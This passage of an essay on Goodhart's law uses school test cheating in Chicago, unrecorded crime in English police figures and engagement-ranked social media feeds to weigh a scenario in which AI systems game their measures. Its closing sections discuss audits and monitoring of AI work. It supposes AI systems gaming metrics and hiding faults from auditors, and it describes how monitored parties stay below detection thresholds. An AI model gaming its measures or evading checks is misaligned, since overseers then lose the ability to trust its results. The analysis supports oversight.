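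In most classes, strange answer patterns and sudden jumps in scores were almost unrelated. But in the classes with the strangest answers, sudden jumps were far more common than expected from the rest of the data. Jacob and Levitt used this excess to estimate that serious cheating took place in at least 4–5% of classrooms each year. Cheating rose in low-scoring classrooms after the new policies came in, but not in average or high-scoring ones.

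In 2002 the city let them test their method by retesting over 100 classrooms a few weeks after the main exam, under conditions that prevented cheating. The table shows the improvement in reading since 2001, in the test's units. The citywide average improvement was 14.3.

| Classrooms | Improvement on the main exam | Improvement on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 |
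| Weak teaching, probably disguised by cheating | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large improvement, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The method identified flagrant cheats and good teachers very well, but it missed most moderate cheating. When Jacob and Levitt altered real answer sheets to imitate a teacher who corrects three consecutive answers for a quarter of the class, they caught 4% of cases. With six consecutive answers for half the class, they caught just under 60%, or 34% if the changes were scattered at random. Teachers can also learn from the published method what to avoid.

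Chicago had reason to look for cheating much sooner. When 23 suspect schools there were retested in the mid-1980s, they did much worse than comparison schools. Yet the answers from 1993 had been available for nine years before the 2002 retests, which led the city to discipline a number of teachers, principals and other staff. Cheating had a limited effect on the citywide figures. An earlier version of the study estimated that it occurred in about 2% of classrooms and accounted for no more than 10% of the rise in scores, according to The Chicago Reporter.

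### Crimes that the police did not record

In Christiano's scenario, a police force lowers its crime figures without reducing crime. Something similar has happened without AI. For *Crime Recording* (2014), HMIC, the police inspectorate, examined all 43 police forces in England and Wales to find out how far people could trust their crime figures. Inspectors took a sample of 6,880 reported crimes and checked whether the police had recorded them.

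The police had failed to record 19% of the crimes reported to them, equivalent to over 800,000 crimes a year. The share was 26% for sexual offences and 33% for violence. Police can also cancel a recorded crime if they find that it didn't happen. Inspectors reviewed 3,246 of these cancellations and found that 664 were wrong, including more than 200 in rape cases.

It is less clear that targets caused this. The inspectors looked for dishonest manipulation and found little hard evidence of it. They mainly blamed poor supervision and officers who didn't know the rules, though several forces accepted that chasing targets had distorted their recording in the past. Earlier that year, a parliamentary committee had called the evidence of distortion "incontrovertible". Civitas' *Police failure to record crime under-estimated by HMIC* quotes the view of Rodger Patrick, a former chief inspector, that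 police figures were nearly useless for measuring crime. The government had abolished its national crime targets in 2010, and no earlier audit was as strict, so nobody can say how much of the 19% was a Goodhart effect rather than ordinary carelessness.

Whatever the cause, the fault was large and went unmeasured for a long time. According to the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Crime Statistics*, criminologists had been describing such problems for at least fifty years. The national recording standard dates from 2002. Inspections published in 2009 and 2012 were narrower or used smaller samples, and the 2012 one judged most forces' arrangements good enough. Stronger pressure came in November 2013, when James Patrick, a serving London constable, and former officers testified to Parliament (Public Administration Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2013). Two months later, the statistics regulator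 withdrew the official quality mark from the figures.

Once someone had measured the problem, the police largely fixed it. HMICFRS's *How effectively do the police record crime?*, from the renamed inspectorate, compares the share of reported crimes that forces recorded in 2014 with the share in 2023–25:

| Type of crime | 2014 | 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|
| All crime | 80.5% | 94.8% |
| Violence | 66.9% | 93.6% |
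| Sexual offences | 74.2% | 95.9% |

About 285,000 crimes a year still go unrecorded. The problem is worst where officers have labelled an incident as antisocial behaviour against a person. Inspectors found that forces had recorded only 51.9% of the crimes among these incidents.

A side effect of the repair is that forces now want to pass inspections, and some have taken the attitude "better record a crime in case HMICFRS fails us", according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2024). Inspectors found that 2.3% of recorded crimes should not have been recorded, which would be about 120,000 a year. The new proxy is still imperfect, but this error is much smaller than the one it replaced.

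The case supports both sides of the argument about Christiano's scenario. Police crime figures remained unreliable for many years despite inspections, and a determined audit then fixed most of the problem. But the audit covered only crimes that people had reported, so a force that frightened victims into silence, as in Christiano's version, would pass it easily. England and Wales have a partial defence against this, because a separate survey asks households about crimes they have experienced, whether or not they told the police. For two decades up to 2014, the survey and the police figures together showed crime falling sharply, so the police figures probably misled people much more about the amount of crime than about whether it was rising or falling.

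### Feeds that rank posts by engagement

Social media feeds are the nearest precedent that involves machine learning. Typically, a model predicts how likely a user is to click on, like, share or comment on each post, and the feed ranks posts by their combined score. Engagement is easy to measure within seconds, unlike whether an hour of reading did the user any good.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that systems built to maximise clicks both learned what people liked and changed them to make their clicks easier to predict. Suppose a user wants politics on half of all days and sport on the others, and the system can't predict which. It gets a click about half the time. If showing angry political posts makes the user want only politics, the system can get a click every time. Russell thinks people with extreme views are more predictable, so such systems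 would push users towards extremes.

For this to happen, something has to reward the system for changing the user. A model trained only to predict the next click isn't rewarded for changing users in ways that lead to clicks months later. But companies also compare versions of a feed over weeks and keep the ones that bring people back, which could favour versions that change users even if nobody intends it. The mechanism is plausible, but there is little public evidence that it has made users more predictable.

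The evidence that engagement is a poor proxy is better. In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", partly because research suggested that passive scrolling was bad for people. The company expected people to spend less time on the site as a result, so it was trying to fix the proxy. The new score gave one point for a like, several for an emoji reaction or a share, and up to 30 for a substantial comment. But people also write long comments when they are angry. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal published in 2021, Facebook's own researchers warned that the change was rewarding outrage, and European political parties told the company that it had led them to post more negative content.

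Facebook's staff noticed this well before the public did. The Washington Post reported from the same leak that in 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing the "angry" reaction were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook reduced the weight of that reaction in stages and set it to zero in September 2020, more than a year after it had the evidence. Users then saw less misinformation and were just as active as before, so the change apparently did the company no harm.

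Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, measured the gap between engagement and preference from outside a company. They asked several hundred American Twitter users to rate posts chosen for them by the platform's algorithm and the latest posts from accounts they followed. Among the political posts, 62% of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52% of the latest posts from followed accounts, and 46% attacked the other political side, compared with 38%. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but not its political posts. Ranking by users' stated preferences, which are also a proxy, reduced the anger and hostility but may also have shown people more posts from their own side.

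It is harder to establish whether ranking changes the users themselves. In an experiment around the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues (2023) switched Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months and found no significant effect on polarisation. But Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down people's feeds on X, formerly Twitter, and found that ten days of this changed users' feelings about the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale.

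*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the difference. Users who switched from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards more conservative positions on some issues, but switching the other way had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after it was turned off. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off can therefore miss changes it has already caused. These findings give some support to Russell's broader point that feeds change people. But none of the three experiments tested whether users became easier to predict, and the effects were far smaller than his stronger statements suggest.

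### Remedies that institutions have tried

An obvious response to a gamed measure is to add more measures. Manheim recommends this because a goal that no measure covers implicitly counts for nothing, but warns that it fails if people can exploit all the measures in the same way. Testing pupils in more subjects doesn't help if they cheat on tests. England's star ratings drew on about 50 measures and still missed a great deal, because trusts supplied much of the data. The patient survey, the Chicago retest and the crime audit each added only one check, but revealed a lot because the people under pressure didn't control it.

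Manheim also suggests limiting how hard people pursue a measure, for example by setting a standard to meet instead of a number to maximise. The hospital targets partly did this. A standard removed the reward for going further, but it also concentrated the cheating at the threshold, where changing an ambulance's recorded time from eight and a half minutes to just under eight was enough to meet the target. The cheating did at least produce a spike just below the threshold that inspectors could find.

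Secrecy and randomness make a measure harder to game. For example, a government could tell managers what it cares about but not which figures it will use, or an evaluator could choose the weights after the work is done. But secrets leak with repeated use, and a rule chosen afterwards may seem unfair or be used to justify a decision already made. Bevan and Hood prefer publishing the procedure but keeping the details unpredictable, as when drivers know where speed cameras are but not whether they are switched on.

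Bevan and Hood illustrate the limits of statistical monitoring with Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who killed at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. Monitoring of deaths, applied to past records, would have identified him in 1988. But Shipman seems to have been able to stop when he thought he was under suspicion, so if he had known the threshold that the monitoring used, he could probably have stayed below it. Bevan and Hood therefore want inspectors to make random visits and talk to staff as well as study figures. In the United States and Australia, inspectors of nursing homes rarely leave without a useful tip from someone who works there.

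Manheim also advises designers to imagine how people will game a measure before they introduce it, to review it at fixed intervals, and to give up on measurement where the incentives would do more harm than good. These steps work only if someone wants to find the faults. In the police case, the inspectorate admitted that it had strongly promoted the target culture. Inspections take place roughly every three to five years, and no one yet knows how accurately most forces record crime between them.

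### Speed, scale and the ability to check

These cases resemble the AI scenario in who noticed the problems and who didn't. People who benefited from a good figure rarely looked for problems with it, and outsiders or junior staff often had to force others to address them. This usually took years, even though many of the people involved knew that gaming was possible.

Such delays would matter much more in a fast-moving transition. The share of reported crimes that the police missed fell from 19.5% to 5.2% in about eleven years, halving roughly every six years. At that rate, a fault would shrink by about four-fifths in the fourteen years before full automation in Erdil's median forecast, but by about a ninth in a single year. Software is easier to change than the habits of 43 police forces, but although Facebook could set a weight to zero overnight, it took far longer to decide to do so.

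If every school or police force used the same AI model, they might all share its faults, leaving investigators nothing normal to compare them with. Jacob and Levitt could recognise cheating because about 95% of classrooms provided a reasonably honest baseline, and the case for England's improvement rests partly on comparison with Scotland and Wales. Replacing staff with AI would also remove many of the people who tip off inspectors. On the other hand, a developer who found a fault in the shared model could correct it everywhere at once.

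The most important difference may be whether auditors can still judge the work. An inspector can read a report of an assault and decide whether the rules required the police to record it, without being as clever as the police force. The number of cases inspectors must read hardly depends on the total. HMIC's 6,880 reports were enough to estimate the national recording rate to within about two percentage points, and a similar sample would do almost as well if an AI system were handling a thousand times as many. Human auditors could therefore keep up with enormous growth in the amount of work, but only while they can tell whether each case they read was handled correctly.
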